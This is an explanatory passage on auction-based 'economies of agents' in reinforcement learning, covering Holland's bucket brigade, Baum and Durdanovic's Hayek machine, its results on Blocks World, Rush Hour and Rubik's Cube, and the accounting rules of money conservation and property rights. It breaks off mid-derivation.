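# Auctioning the right to act: economies of agents in reinforcement learning

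## What does it mean to auction the right to act?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards for the results, and changes its behaviour to earn more reward. In most such programs, a single decision rule, called the policy, picks every action. A smaller line of work, which goes back to the 1980s, replaces this central policy with many small modules that bid against one another for the right to take the next action. The winning module pays for this right, acts, keeps any reward that follows, and then sells the right to the highest bidder in the new situation.

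Here, an agent is one such module, with a way of acting and a way of bidding, and the system is all the agents together. (Some papers say "primitive" and "society" instead.) Each agent pursues its own profit, while the designer cares about the total reward the system earns from its environment. These aims can conflict, and most research on such systems is about rules that align them.

The best-known early design is the Hayek machine, which the computer scientist Eric Baum introduced in 1996 and later developed with Igor Durdanovic. Its agents trade in first-price auctions, in which the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020) introduced second-price auctions, in which the winner pays only the runner-up's bid. The two designs give agents different incentives because a winner's own bid sets the price only in a first-price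 auction.

### The decision problem

Rush Hour is a sliding puzzle played on a six-by-six grid. Cars of two lengths can move forward or backward but cannot turn, and the player has to get one marked car out of the exit. Baum and Durdanovic (2000) used it as one of their tests in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*. It has all the parts of a sequential decision problem.

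A state is a complete description of the situation, here the arrangement of the cars. An action changes one state into another, possibly with some randomness. A reward is a number that the environment returns after an action, and in Rush Hour it is zero until the marked car gets out. If the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, not on how the player got there, the problem is a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning.

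The learner's goal is to maximize the total reward. Many formulations give later rewards less weight using a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. The total is then r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward at the first step. With γ = 1, a reward counts the same whenever it arrives.

Two quantities describe how good things are partway through. The Q-value of an action in a state, Q(s, a), is the total reward to expect if the learner takes action a now and makes the best choices afterwards. The state value, V(s), is the highest Q-value available in that state. Each has a definition in terms of the other:

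Q(s, a) = expected value of ( r(s, a) + γ · V(s′) )

V(s) = the largest Q(s, a) over all actions a

Here s′ is the state that follows. Suppose a puzzle gives a reward of 10 on the final move and γ is 0.9. The right move has a Q-value of 10 when the player is one move from the end, 9 at two moves, and 8.1 at three. A wasted move at three moves from the end, which leaves the player still three moves away, has a Q-value of 0.9 × 8.1, or 7.29. A player who knew all the Q-values would not need to plan ahead, because picking the move with the largest Q-value at each step would be enough.

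But nobody gives the learner these numbers. One Rush Hour solution that Baum and Durdanovic report took 106 actions, with a single reward at the end. That reward does not show which actions cleared the way for the marked car and which, if any, did nothing useful. The credit assignment problem is to work out which earlier actions deserve credit for a later reward. Holland (1985), in *Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm*, described it as deciding which early rules should get credit for "setting the stage" for later successes, and traced it back to Arthur Samuel's 1959 work on checkers-playing programs.

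### From one policy to many bidders

In the usual approach, the policy is a function with many parameters, often a neural network, and a training algorithm adjusts them all to raise one quantity, the expected total reward. In *Decentralized reinforcement learning*, a plain-language account of their research, Chang and Kaushik (2020) compare this to a command economy, because one central objective determines both what the system does and how its parts receive credit.

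In an auction-based system, every agent bids at each state for the right to act. Each agent represents one way of acting, which might be a single action such as "go left", a routine that opens a door, or a function that rotates an image. The highest bidder's way of acting determines what happens next. No component computes the best action for the system as a whole, but if each agent bid the Q-value of its own action, the highest bidder would always be the agent that should act.

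Credit then passes between agents through prices. An agent needs only the price it paid and the price it received when it sold, even if the reward arrives fifty steps later, because the buyer's bid already includes an estimate of what lies ahead. Holland valued this kind of scheme because it needs no complicated bookkeeping over long sequences of actions, but he also pointed out that it can be slow. Credit moves back only one step each time the system repeats the sequence, so it takes roughly n repetitions to reach an action n steps before the payoff, unless some longer-lasting rule connects the two.

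Another disadvantage of decentralization is that the agents in an auction change their bids as they learn, and one agent's best bid may depend on the others' bids. A central policy avoids this problem because its environment stays the same while it learns.

### One episode, step by step

An episode is one run through the task, from a starting state until the task ends. During an episode, the agents trade what *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) calls the "right to act and collect reward". The owner of this right has sole control of the next action and receives any reward the action brings, plus the price the next buyer pays.

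In each round, the agents look at the current state and bid. In the Hayek machine, no agent can bid more money than it holds. The highest bidder pays the previous winner, then acts, which changes the state, and collects any reward. The agents then bid on the new state, and the next winner pays the agent that just acted. Losing bidders pay and receive nothing.

The episode of 106 actions shows how the money moves. Baum and Durdanovic list the winners, their bids and the final reward of 13. The last two columns are calculated from those figures and leave out a small fee for computing time and the share of profits that agents pass to the agents that created them.

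| Auction | Winner | Bid paid | Paid to | Reward | Resale price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1052 | 6.749 | the house | 0 | 7.369 | 0.620 |
| 2 | A1011 | 7.369 | A1052 | 0 | 9.208 | 1.839 |
| 3 | A1006 | 9.208 | A1011 | 0 | 13.741 | 4.533 |
| 4 | A1198 | 13.741 | A1006 | 0 | 13.853 | 0.112 |
| 5 | A1198 | 13.853 | itself | 13 | none | −0.853 |

Each winner here took between 14 and 35 actions before the next auction, so "the next action" can mean a whole burst of moves.

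There is no previous winner to receive the first payment. In Baum and Durdanovic's program, the money goes "to world". Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's version instead starts with an original owner who collects it. We can call whichever party outside the economy takes this payment the house.

At the last step, the right to act is worth only the reward that the final action brings, because nobody will buy it once the episode is over. An agent that pays for it and then fails to finish the puzzle loses its whole payment. Baum and Durdanovic observed that bids stayed low in episodes that ended without a solution, which suggests that the agents had learned to tell a promising position from a poor one.

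Agent A1198 won twice in a row. It already owned the right to act when the fifth auction began, outbid everyone else, and so paid itself. The fifth bid therefore made no difference to its wealth. Over the two rounds it paid 13.741 to A1006 and collected 13 from the environment, a loss of 0.741. Part of A1006's large profit thus came out of A1198's overestimate, and only the rest reflects real progress on the puzzle. One episode is a noisy guide to who deserves credit. (A1198 stayed in business because it made money on other puzzles.)

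With these payments and no discounting, a winner's profit is its reward plus the next winning bid minus its own bid. When we add up the profits over an episode, each resale price appears once as income and once as a cost, so the resale prices cancel and leave the total reward minus the first payment. In the table, that is 13 − 6.749 = 6.251, the sum of the last column. The agents as a group can get richer only through reward from outside or by paying the house less for the opening position.

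Chang and colleagues keep this cycle but discount the resale price. In their version the right to act is worth

reward now + γ × highest bid at the next step

to the agent that wins it. This has the same form as the definition of the Q-value above, with the next winning bid standing in for the value of the next state. If later bids are accurate, the agent that sells to those bidders can work out its own Q-value from prices alone.

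### Two ways to set the price

The simplest test environment in Chang and colleagues' paper has one state and four actions, which earn rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Since there is no next step and no resale, each agent's value for winning is just the reward for its action. A truthful bid equals that value.

If all four agents bid truthfully in a first-price auction, the agent worth 0.8 wins, pays 0.8, and makes no profit. If it bid 0.61 instead, it would still win and would keep 0.19. Economists call this bid shading. The right agent still acts in this example, but if it shaded its bid too far, to 0.55 for instance, a worse agent would win and act instead. In a chain of auctions, shading also lowers the income of whoever sold the state, which distorts the signal that earlier agents receive.

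In a second-price auction with the same truthful bids, the agent that values the right to act at 0.8 wins and pays 0.6. Its profit is 0.2, and would still be 0.2 if it had bid 0.7, because its own bid does not set its price. The economist William Vickrey analysed this rule in 1961, and papers often call it the Vickrey auction.

The second-price rule creates a complication when agents trade in sequence. In the basic version of Chang and colleagues' scheme, the seller receives the highest bid, but the buyer pays only the second-highest. If the bids in the example were for a state that an earlier agent had produced, that agent would receive 0.8, the buyer would pay 0.6, and the auctioneer would have to supply the missing 0.2. Chang and colleagues address this by giving every agent a clone that acts the same way, so that the two highest bids should be equal.

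In game theory, a self-interested bidder's dominant strategy is the way of bidding that serves it best whatever the other agents do, so it does not have to guess their plans. In a single second-price auction where each bidder knows its own value, truthful bidding is dominant. In a first-price auction, an agent's best bid depends on what the others bid. The 0.8 agent could safely bid 0.61 only because it knew that its closest rival would bid 0.6.

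A Nash equilibrium is a weaker notion, a set of strategies, one for each agent, from which no agent gains by deviating alone. Agents in equilibrium may still do badly as a group. Chang and colleagues give the example of a second-price auction between two agents, one that values winning at 1 and another that values it at 2. The first bids 100 and the second bids 0. The first wins and pays nothing, so it can't do better by changing its bid. The second could win only by bidding over 100, and would then pay 100 for something worth 2, so it can't gain by changing its bid either. This is a Nash equilibrium, even though the agent that values winning less always gets to act. A proof that good behaviour is a Nash equilibrium therefore doesn't show that agents learning by trial and error will reach it.

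### Where the idea came from

The usual starting point is Holland's 1985 bucket brigade, which uses a system of if-then rules that post messages for other rules to read. Every rule has a strength, which serves as its money. Rules whose conditions match the current messages bid a fraction of their strength to become active, and more specific rules bid a larger fraction. If a rule with a strength of 80 becomes active by bidding a quarter of it, the rule pays 20 and has 60 left. The 20 is split equally among the rules whose messages it responded to. Holland compared each rule to a "middleman" who buys from suppliers and survives only by selling at a profit. In this analogy, the environment is the final customer.

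Holland's system differs from an auction for sole control because several rules can be active at once, and all active rules share any payment from the environment equally. A fixed formula sets each rule's bid. According to Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, Jürgen Schmidhuber instead let agents determine their own bids in his 1987 thesis, and he imposed credit conservation so that trades between agents could no longer create money.

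In *Markets and Computation*, Miller and Drexler (1988) made a separate argument about software in general. They proposed that programs should buy and sell computing resources, such as processor time and storage, from one another. They argued that programmers had already reinvented property rights when they began to write software as objects whose data other objects cannot alter. Prices would be the next step, since a program that sells its output for more than its inputs cost is adding value as judged by the rest of the system, and it can check this without any other information about that system. They also conceded a limit that applies to any economy of very small agents. Below a certain transaction size, the overhead of accounting and negotiation outweighs the benefit of flexibility.

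Miller and Drexler were not designing a reinforcement learner, but Baum and Durdanovic cite them for the principles behind the Hayek machine, which joined the two strands. In the abstract of *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (1996), Baum reports that the market price comes to approximate the future reward from using a given agent, and that the market then selects the agent with the highest estimate. This was an observation about how the system behaved. Chang and colleagues wrote in 2020 that they knew of no proof that any of these earlier bidding schemes optimized the reward of the whole system, and they turned to second-price auctions to supply one. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) applies the same cycle to agents built on language models, but it returns to first-price payment and lets the agents learn to shade their bids.

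## How did the Hayek machine work, and what did it learn to solve?

By 2000, Baum and Durdanovic had reached the fourth version of the Hayek machine. All four versions used the same cycle of bidding, acting and reselling, and differed mainly in the programming language of their agents. A variant of Hayek3 solved the Rush Hour puzzle in the example above. Hayek3 is the easiest version to follow because Baum and Durdanovic give its pseudocode.

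### An auction in Hayek3

An agent in Hayek3 is a small computer program with a sum of money, its wealth. One part of the program takes actions in the world. It can contain loops and conditional tests, so a single agent can make dozens of moves in one turn. The other part is a formula that looks at the world and returns a number. Each auction goes as follows:

1. Every agent runs its actions on a copy of the current world.
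2. The agent applies its formula to the state it has reached in the copy. The result serves as its estimate of what that state is worth.
3. The agent bids this number or its entire wealth, whichever is smaller. An agent whose formula returns 80 but which holds only 50 bids 50.
4. The highest bidder pays the previous winner, and its actions take effect in the real world. Reward and resale then follow as in the Rush Hour example.

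An agent therefore bids on the state it would produce, not the state it finds. This keeps the bidding formulas simple, because they don't have to predict anything. If two agents both count correctly placed blocks, the one whose moves would place more of them bids higher. But agents must be able to try out moves without consequences, which is possible in puzzles with fixed rules but not in many practical tasks.

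The agents' programs are typed S-expressions, the nested lists of the programming language Lisp with a type attached to each part. For instance, a colour can only be compared with another colour, not a number. The programs begin as random code and change by random mutation, and the types rule out many mutations that would produce nonsense.

### Birth, tax and removal

The system starts with one hand-written agent, Seed, which has no money, never bids, and only creates other agents out of random code. At this stage new agents cost nothing, so any agent can create more. Eventually one of Seed's descendants finds a solution by chance and earns a reward. From then on, every new agent needs starting capital equal to the largest reward, which was 200 in runs with rewards of up to 200. That is enough for any sensible bid, since no state can lead to more than the largest reward.

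The parent supplies this capital. At each auction, every agent with more than ten times the starting capital creates a mutated copy of itself, so in the example an agent needs over 2,000 to reproduce. In return for the capital, the child pays its parent a tenth of its profits plus a small constant sum. Baum and Durdanovic compare the parent to an investor. They found that performance changed little when they set the parent's share anywhere between zero and a quarter.

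Every agent also pays a tax on computing time, typically one millionth of a unit of money for each instruction it executes. The tax gives an advantage to agents that reach the same result with less computation.

An agent leaves the system when its wealth falls below its starting capital, and whatever it has left goes back to its parent. A parent that stakes 200 on a bad child therefore loses only what the child lost. The child starts with no wealth above the threshold, so a loss on its first trade removes it. If its formula returns 150 for a state that the next agent will buy for only 20, the child wins the auction, pays 150, gets back 20, and leaves the system. The agent that sold to it keeps the 150.

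This arrangement replaces the fitness score that an evolutionary algorithm normally needs. Nobody has to measure how much each agent contributes to a solution, because wealth determines which agents survive and reproduce. But new agents often won auctions and ruined the attempt, so the average reward during training was lower than the same population could earn when no new agents were being created.

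### Blocks World and the first Hayek machine

Blocks World was the main test for all four versions. Baum and Durdanovic's form of the puzzle has four stacks of coloured blocks. Stack 0 is a template of n blocks, which the system can see but not move. The other three stacks hold the same n blocks in a random arrangement, and the system can pick up the top block of any of these and drop it on another. It has to build a copy of the template on stack 1 and then declare "Done".

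The system earns a reward of n for a correct declaration, and nothing if the declaration is false or it exceeds the limit of 10n·log₂(k) actions, where k is the number of colours. With 200 blocks and three colours, the limit is about 3,170 actions. A 200-block template can take 3²⁰⁰ forms, or about 10⁹⁵, so the system can't learn a separate response to each one. It also has only three stacks to work on, so to reach a deep block it must move all the blocks above it back and forth, as in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle.

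Hayek1, the 1996 machine, consisted of simple condition-action rules, somewhat like those in Holland's bucket brigade. Baum reported that new agents could enter its market if and only if they had greater expected utility than their direct competitors. *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds* (Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber, 2001) describes a reimplementation of Hayek4 in which a new agent always bids 0.01 more than the highest existing bid, which has roughly this effect.

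Suppose the best established agent bids 8.00. The newcomer bids 8.01, wins, and acts. If the state it produces sells for 9.00, it makes a profit and stays. If the state sells for 7.00, it loses 1.01 and will soon run out of money. Each successful entry also pushes the price up a little, towards what the right to act is worth. The newcomer only has to earn more than the established agent's bid, which may be less than that agent earns, but this gap narrows as competition drives bids up. Hayek3 needs no special rule for newcomers, because a new agent's formula produces a bid from the start.

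Hayek1 could solve large Blocks World problems only if it received a reward during training whenever an action partly advanced the solution. Baum and Durdanovic's explanation is that, in any such economy where the only reward comes at the end, an agent recovers its payment only if the next agent bids at least as much. A chain of agents is therefore stable only if bids rise, on average, from one agent to the next.

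Many sensible programs break this requirement. A human programmer would naturally use high bids to give some rules priority. Suppose a rule for removing a wrong block bids 8, so that it beats a general-purpose rule that bids 5. Once the wrong block is gone, the general rule acts. The first rule has paid 8 and received 5, so it loses 3 every time the two rules do what the programmer wanted. A reward of more than 3 for removing the block would make the rule profitable, but then the designer has to know in advance what counts as progress.

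In later versions, Baum and Durdanovic looked for a better language. Hayek2, described in *Toward Code Evolution By Artificial Economies* (1998), used a machine language inspired by Tierra, Thomas Ray's simulation of evolving computer programs. It did better on Blocks World than their hill-climbing and genetic programs, but two years later they called the language ineffective and incomprehensible to humans. Hayek4, described in *An Artificial Economy of Post Production Systems* (2000), used rules that match patterns in a string of symbols. This language can express any computation, and Hayek4 found a program that solves Blocks World problems of any size. Each agent had a rule, an action, a bid and some wealth. *Economy of Minds* (2026) adapts this design to agents built on language models.

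### How Hayek3 solved Blocks World

Training began with one-block problems. Once the system had solved one, the program gradually presented larger problems as the success rate rose and went back to smaller ones if it fell.

In the most successful runs, the language included a ready-made function, NumCorrect, that counts how many blocks on stack 1 match the template, starting from the bottom and stopping at the first mismatch. With this function, Hayek3 learned within a few hundred thousand training problems to solve 100-block problems almost every time. The best run solved nearly 90% of 200-block problems with three colours. Training took about a week on a 450 MHz Pentium 2, after which the system could solve a new 200-block problem in a few seconds. Hundreds of agents acted one after another in each solution, and the only reward came at the end.

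The trained population had 1,000 agents or more. Their bidding formulas looked complicated, but almost all of them worked out to

bid ≈ A × NumCorrect + B

where A and B are roughly constant for each agent. The agents fell into three groups. A few "cleaners" unstack several blocks from stack 1 and put them elsewhere, and they have a positive B. About a thousand "stackers" shuffle blocks between stacks 2 and 3 and add several to stack 1, and their B is small or negative. "Closers" bid much like stackers, with a slightly higher B, and declare "Done".

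An example with made-up numbers shows how the agents divide the labour. Let A be 1 for every agent, and let B be 1 for cleaners, 0 for stackers and 0.1 for closers. Suppose the two lowest blocks on stack 1 are right and the third is wrong. A stacker can't improve NumCorrect, because anything it adds goes on top of the wrong block, so it bids 2. A cleaner that removes only the wrong block and those above it leaves NumCorrect at 2, so it bids 3 and wins. Once the wrong blocks are gone, a stacker that can add three correct blocks brings NumCorrect to 5, so it bids 5 and beats the cleaner.

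Hundreds of stackers try different sequences of moves at each auction, and the one that makes the most progress bids the most. When stack 1 matches the template, moving its blocks would lower NumCorrect, so a closer wins the auction and ends the problem.

The order "clear, then build, then stop" comes from the bids, not from a plan held by any one agent. Prices also rise as stack 1 fills up, as a stable chain requires. Hayek3's agents can produce this pattern because they compute a new bid for every state, so the same stacker bids low at the start of a problem and high near the end. In Baum and Durdanovic's data, the system began to solve problems effectively at the same time as the winning bids in the first and last auctions diverged.

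The strategy can stall when the next block the system needs lies under five or ten others, because the system may have no agent whose moves can uncover it. This happens more often with more colours. In runs with 10 or 20 colours, Hayek3 evolved up to 3,000 agents and consistently solved problems of up to 50 blocks.

NumCorrect gives the agents a nearly complete measure of progress, so they only have to learn how to make progress and how to convert the count into a price. Baum and Durdanovic therefore also ran Hayek3 without it. The agents evolved an approximation of NumCorrect, a loop that counts matching positions but doesn't check for empty ones, and solved problems of about 50 blocks.

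To get from this approximation to the exact function, a program has to gain several pieces of code at once, because none is useful alone. Baum and Durdanovic made this step easier by adding an instruction, R(a, b), which runs code a half the time and code b the other half. If a is an improvement and b isn't, an agent with R(a, b) earns more than it would with b alone but less than with a alone. A later mutation can then replace R(a, b) with a. With R, Hayek3 consistently found the exact form of NumCorrect. However, the evolved loop ran so slowly that training took perhaps 100 times as long, and after a week the system reliably solved only 20-block problems.

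### How strong is the comparison with other methods?

Baum and Durdanovic ran several rival methods on Blocks World. In temporal-difference learning, a neural network learns to predict future reward from each state, and the program picks the move that leads to the state with the highest predicted reward. In genetic programming, a population of complete programs evolves through mutation and recombination, and each program has to solve the whole problem alone. Some rivals had an easier task because the experimenters ended the problem as soon as the stack was right, so the program didn't have to declare "Done".

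| Method | NumCorrect available | Has to declare "Done" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hayek3 | yes | yes | 100 blocks almost always; nearly 90% at 200 blocks in the best run |
| Hayek3 | no | yes | about 50 blocks |
| Hayek3 with the random instruction | no | yes | 20 blocks after a week |
| Temporal-difference learning | yes | no | about 8 blocks, then unstable |
| Temporal-difference learning | no | no | 4 blocks |
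| Genetic programming | in some runs | yes | 70% at 3 blocks, 30% at 4 |
| Genetic programming | in some runs | no | 80% at 4 blocks, 30% at 5 |

Small differences in tuning can't explain a gap this large. Hayek3 without NumCorrect also solved much larger problems than any rival with it, so the hand-supplied function can't account for the whole advantage.

But the same two researchers designed Hayek3 and set up its competitors, some of which had handicaps. The neural network had a fixed number of inputs, which covered only the top five blocks of each stack. Genetic programming is a fairer comparison because it used the same language as Hayek3.

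Even there, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the auction, because Hayek3 differs from its rivals in more than how it assigns credit. It also learns "macroactions", long sequences of moves that it evaluates only at the end. Baum and Durdanovic consider macroactions critical because it is very hard to learn a formula that recognizes progress after one block has moved. They tested this with a system that evolved evaluation formulas in Hayek3's language but had to choose one block move at a time, and it solved only single-digit problems. Their control runs with altered economic rules are better evidence for the auction itself, since cooperation broke down even though the agents and language stayed the same.

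Planning programs do much better than these learning methods, but they solve a different problem. A planner is given the goal and searches for a solution to one puzzle, while Hayek3 had to discover the goal from rewards and learn a method that worked on new puzzles. According to Baum and Durdanovic, the best planner of the time, published by Koehler in 1998, solved a related 80-block problem in 5 minutes and a 100-block one in 11. Its problems were also easier in one respect, because every block started directly on the table. Hayek3 never learned a fully general method. A person can write a short recursive program that handles stacks of any height, but Baum and Durdanovic doubted that Hayek3's language could express one.

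### Rubik's Cube and Rush Hour

Baum and Durdanovic report that Hayek learned to unscramble "about half" of a randomly scrambled Rubik's Cube, meaning half of the cube's surface or pieces, not half of the cubes it tried. Each cube was scrambled with 100 random turns, and the reward depended on how much of the cube was right when Hayek declared "Done". When the reward counted correct squares, Hayek learned to gain about 20 of the 54. When the reward counted correct pieces in a fixed order, it learned to place about 10, which means the whole first layer and two pieces of the middle layer.

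In a different set-up, the system got a reward only for solving the cube, but training began with cubes one turn away from the solution. The researchers also supplied a function that counted correct squares. After a few days, the system solved 80% of cubes scrambled with 20 quarter-turns and 40% of those scrambled with 30.

Progress stopped after a few days with every reward and language they tried. As more of the cube is solved, a useful sequence of moves has to fix something new without disturbing what is already right. These sequences get longer, and half of one is usually useless, so random mutation becomes exponentially less likely to find the next one. An auction can reward a useful program once it exists, but it doesn't make the program easier to discover. Hayek4 had the same difficulty on the cube, despite its more powerful language.

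Rush Hour required another new language, in which agents used a pointer that began at the marked car. The instruction PUSH moved the pointer to whichever car was in the way, so an agent could work backwards from the exit, one obstacle at a time. The researchers ranked the game's 40 puzzles by how many moves a random search needed, which ranged from about 1,400 to about 210,000. The reward for solving a complete puzzle was its rank, so the solution in the earlier example earned 13. During training, the program removed cars from each puzzle and put them back as the success rate rose.

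Hayek3 solved 15 of the 40 puzzles across all its runs. The best run could solve nine, and a typical run about five. It solved none of the ten puzzles that took random search the longest. Its solutions were usually chains of two to five agents, much shorter than in Blocks World.

Genetic programming, using the same instructions, learned to solve puzzles with cars missing but never a complete one, even when Baum and Durdanovic trained it on puzzle 1 alone. They acknowledged that a better way of increasing the difficulty might have helped. The Rush Hour result is good evidence that Hayek3 could learn something that genetic programming, its nearest rival, couldn't under similar training, but Hayek3 still couldn't solve most of the game.

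### Agents that create agents

If the main obstacle is finding new programs, one answer is to let the economy learn how to search for them. In the basic version of Hayek3, new agents are random mutations of wealthy ones. Baum and Durdanovic also tried a version with "creation agents", which never bid and get their money from the profits of the agents they create. They used this version for the Rubik's Cube and Rush Hour runs and for some Blocks World runs.

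A creation agent can write a new agent directly or modify a randomly chosen one by finding and replacing a particular pattern in its code. Every agent pays its creator a tenth of its profits plus a small constant sum. If the agent is a modified one, the creator splits this income equally with whoever holds the rights to the original code. Creation agents that produce profitable agents get richer and can create more, and those whose agents lose money eventually disappear.

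Baum and Durdanovic tested whether creation agents had learned anything useful by running a control on Blocks World, in which the program replaced each agent the creation agents made with a random mutation. After a week, the version that kept the agents they made performed 30% to 50% better than the control.

The creation agents had evidently learned something about writing good agents. But matching patterns took a lot of computing time, and the full system did no better than the basic version with simple mutation. Baum and Durdanovic concluded that the technique was probably impractical in its current form, though a better language or a harder problem might change that.

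### A reimplementation with memory

In a 2001 study, Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber independently rebuilt Hayek4, the version that had found a general solution to Blocks World, and called it "rather difficult to reproduce".

In the first test, the program started with the five rules that make up the general solution, and no new agents were allowed. It worked reliably, reaching stacks of 20 blocks within 800 problems and 30 within 1,000. Progress became much slower when new agents could be created, even with mutation still off. The suspected cause was the bidding rule for new agents. Each one bids 0.01 above everyone else, so it always wins its first auction, even against a population that already solves the puzzle perfectly.

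When the program had to find the rules by itself, it typically got no further than stacks of about five blocks. Kwee and colleagues wrote that keeping Hayek stable "still seems to remain an art". Baum and Durdanovic had reported that Hayek3's behaviour didn't depend much on the exact parameter settings, but they had done only a little tuning and saw considerable random variation between runs.

The failure doesn't refute the original result, because Kwee and colleagues made three changes, any of which could matter. They allowed each agent one rule instead of several, paid a fixed reward of 100 regardless of problem size, and added a temporal-difference update to the bids. Still, they were another laboratory trying to repeat the general Blocks World solution, and they fell far short.

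In the Hayek experiments on puzzles, the agents could look at the whole current state. Kwee and colleagues' second experiment instead used a small maze in which an agent sees only whether there is a wall to its north, east, south and west. The system starts on the left or the right side and has to reach food in the middle. Two positions look identical, but the correct move is east in one and west in the other, so no rule that depends only on what the agent sees can get both right.

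The researchers added one bit of memory that agents could read and overwrite. Writing to memory counted as an action, so an agent had to buy the right to do it and could earn its money back from the next buyer. After about 1,000 attempts, the system had learned to set the bit to 0 when arriving from the left and 1 when arriving from the right. One agent then went east when the bit was 0, and another went west when it was 1.

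The population had grown to 1,000 or more agents and then shrunk to eight. All eight bid 100, the full value of the food. An agent that only wrote to memory could therefore survive without touching the food, because the next agent paid 100 for the state it left behind. Some routes included an unnecessary write, and the maze was about as simple as a test of memory can be.

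## Why must everything be owned and money be conserved?

In the maze experiment by Kwee and colleagues, no part of the program checked whether an agent had helped reach the food. The system relied on payments to link each agent's profit to the final reward, and that link depends on simple accounting.

### Why the prices cancel

In the Rush Hour example, the resale prices cancelled when we added up the agents' profits. To write this in symbols, let r(t) be the reward that the winner at step t collects, p(t) the price it pays, and p(t+1) the price at which it resells (zero if step t is the last). Its profit is

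profit(t) = r(t) + p(t+1) − p(t)

The next winner's profit contains −p(t+1), so in an episode of any length only the rewards and the first payment remain:

sum of all profits = total reward − first payment

In the maze, where the food and every bid were worth 100, the sum is 100 − 100 = 0. This is arithmetic, so it holds whether the agents bid wisely, foolishly or at random. But it does require that each reward goes to one agent and that each buyer's payment reaches the seller in full. If money can enter or leave the economy in other ways, the equation becomes

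sum of all profits = total reward − first payment + money added − money drained

If money is not conserved, agents can get rich from added money while the total reward stays at zero. They can also go broke while solving the task if money leaves the system faster than rewards come in.

### What changes with discounting

In Chang and colleagues' version, sellers discount the resale price because they sell one step after they buy, and a reward one step later is worth only γ times as much to the system.

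Suppose there is a single reward of 10 at the end. If sellers ignored the delay, the last agent would pay up to 10 for the right to act, and so would every agent before it. A route of thirty steps would be worth as much as a route of three. With discounting, the most an agent can afford to pay falls with each extra step, as the Q-values do, so agents have a reason to prefer the shorter route.

An agent's profit is now r(t) + γ·p(t+1) − p(t). To make the prices cancel, we have to weight each profit by γᵗ, just as we weight the rewards. The seller at step t then contributes +γᵗ⁺¹·p(t+1), and the buyer at step t+1 contributes −γᵗ⁺¹·p(t+1). What remains is

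discounted sum of profits = discounted total reward − first payment

A seller can discount a price without any money disappearing. If the buyer pays 10 and the seller receives 10 but treats it as 9 when deciding how much to bid, the trade conserves money. If the seller's account grows by only 9, the trade destroys one unit of money. The essay *price recursion is the rational theory of reward*, published on the forum LessWrong, describes a market in which the discount factor is the physical rate at which a producer turns inputs into outputs. If an owner's action turns one unit of a good into 0.9 units, the owner has only 0.9 units left to sell, at the full price.

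Discounting causes a problem if wealth decides which agents survive. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that buys for 9 and sells for 10 has a discounted profit of zero, but it gets richer by 1 with every trade. The Hayek machine avoids this because its agents don't discount. Baum and Durdanovic considered not discounting the most logical choice for tasks with separate episodes, although they found that a discount factor of about 0.9 stabilized some of their comparison runs with temporal-difference learning. The tax on computing time and the limit on the number of actions still give the agents a reason to finish quickly.

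### Baum's three conditions

The Hayek machine follows three rules:

- Some agent owns everything.
- Trades between agents are voluntary.
- Trades conserve money, so what one agent pays, another receives.

Baum and Durdanovic claim that if these conditions hold, and if agents make only profitable trades, a new agent can earn money only by increasing the total payment from the world to the system. Agents that accept bad trades lose their money to others and disappear. In the limit, only agents that work together to get money from the world survive.

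The system meets the first condition by auctioning the whole world to one agent at a time, so it is always clear which agent earned what.

The second condition holds because the owner can bid in the auction too, so it is not forced to sell to a rival. Suppose the owner expects to earn 10 by acting again, and the best rival bid is 7. The owner can bid 8, win, and pay the 8 to itself, giving up only the 7 the rival would have paid. If the rival had bid 12, the owner would have done better to sell. In the Rush Hour example, agent A1198 kept control by winning the auction and paying itself.

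An owner that is short of cash has less protection. In Hayek3's pseudocode, the program deducts the price as soon as an agent wins, so the agent has less to bid in the next auction. A new agent that starts with 200 and pays 150 for the world has 50 left. Even if it could earn 160 by acting again, a rival could take the world for 51. The owner avoids such a loss only if other agents also recognize what the world is worth and bid up the price.

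The right to refuse can also be too strong. Since an owner pays itself, it could keep the world indefinitely without doing anything useful. In the Hayek experiments, the limit on actions eventually ends the episode. For tasks that never end, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh suggest charging the owner a small, fixed fraction of its wealth as rent at each step. At 1%, an owner with 500 units would pay 5 for the first step of delay. This rent removes money from the economy and weakens the owner's rights, but it gives an idle owner a reason to sell.

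Conserving money isn't enough without property rights. Kwee and colleagues compare the Hayek machine with PSALM3, one of the designs in Schmidhuber's 1987 thesis. PSALM3 conserved credit, but its agents could take money from one another and use it for a while in ways that didn't help the system. The sum of profits is still correct, because one agent's gain from theft is another's loss. But an agent's wealth no longer reflects its own trades, so an agent that steals can survive without ever producing a state that another agent would buy.

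### The comparison with the first welfare theorem

Baum set out the theory behind these rules in *Manifesto for an Evolutionary Economics of Intelligence* (1998). In the abstract, he describes a result "analogous to the First Theorem of Welfare Economics". The result shows how to assign credit so that rational agents will collaborate on a reinforcement learning task, even if their computing power is limited.

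The first welfare theorem in economics gives conditions under which a market equilibrium is Pareto efficient, meaning that no change could make one person better off without making another worse off. One condition is that there are no externalities, such as pollution, where one person's actions affect others without any payment. Baum's property rights play a similar role by stopping agents from gaining or losing except through trade.

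Pareto efficiency is usually a weak standard, because an outcome in which one person owns almost everything can satisfy it. It is stronger when everyone cares only about money and can transfer it freely. If a different plan would earn the group 12 instead of 10, the agents that gain could compensate those that lose and still have 2 left over. Under these conditions, a Pareto-efficient outcome must therefore earn the largest possible total.

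However, the first welfare theorem doesn't explain how a market reaches equilibrium. Baum treats this as a separate question in his abstract, where he conjectures that an economy that starts with agents that know little and aren't rational can still learn complex tasks in a feasible amount of time. He supports the conjecture with two working programs, not a proof.

### Can a newcomer profit without helping?

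We can test the claim about new agents by comparing the sum of profits before and after one arrives:

newcomer's profit = change in total reward − change in first payment − change in the other agents' profits

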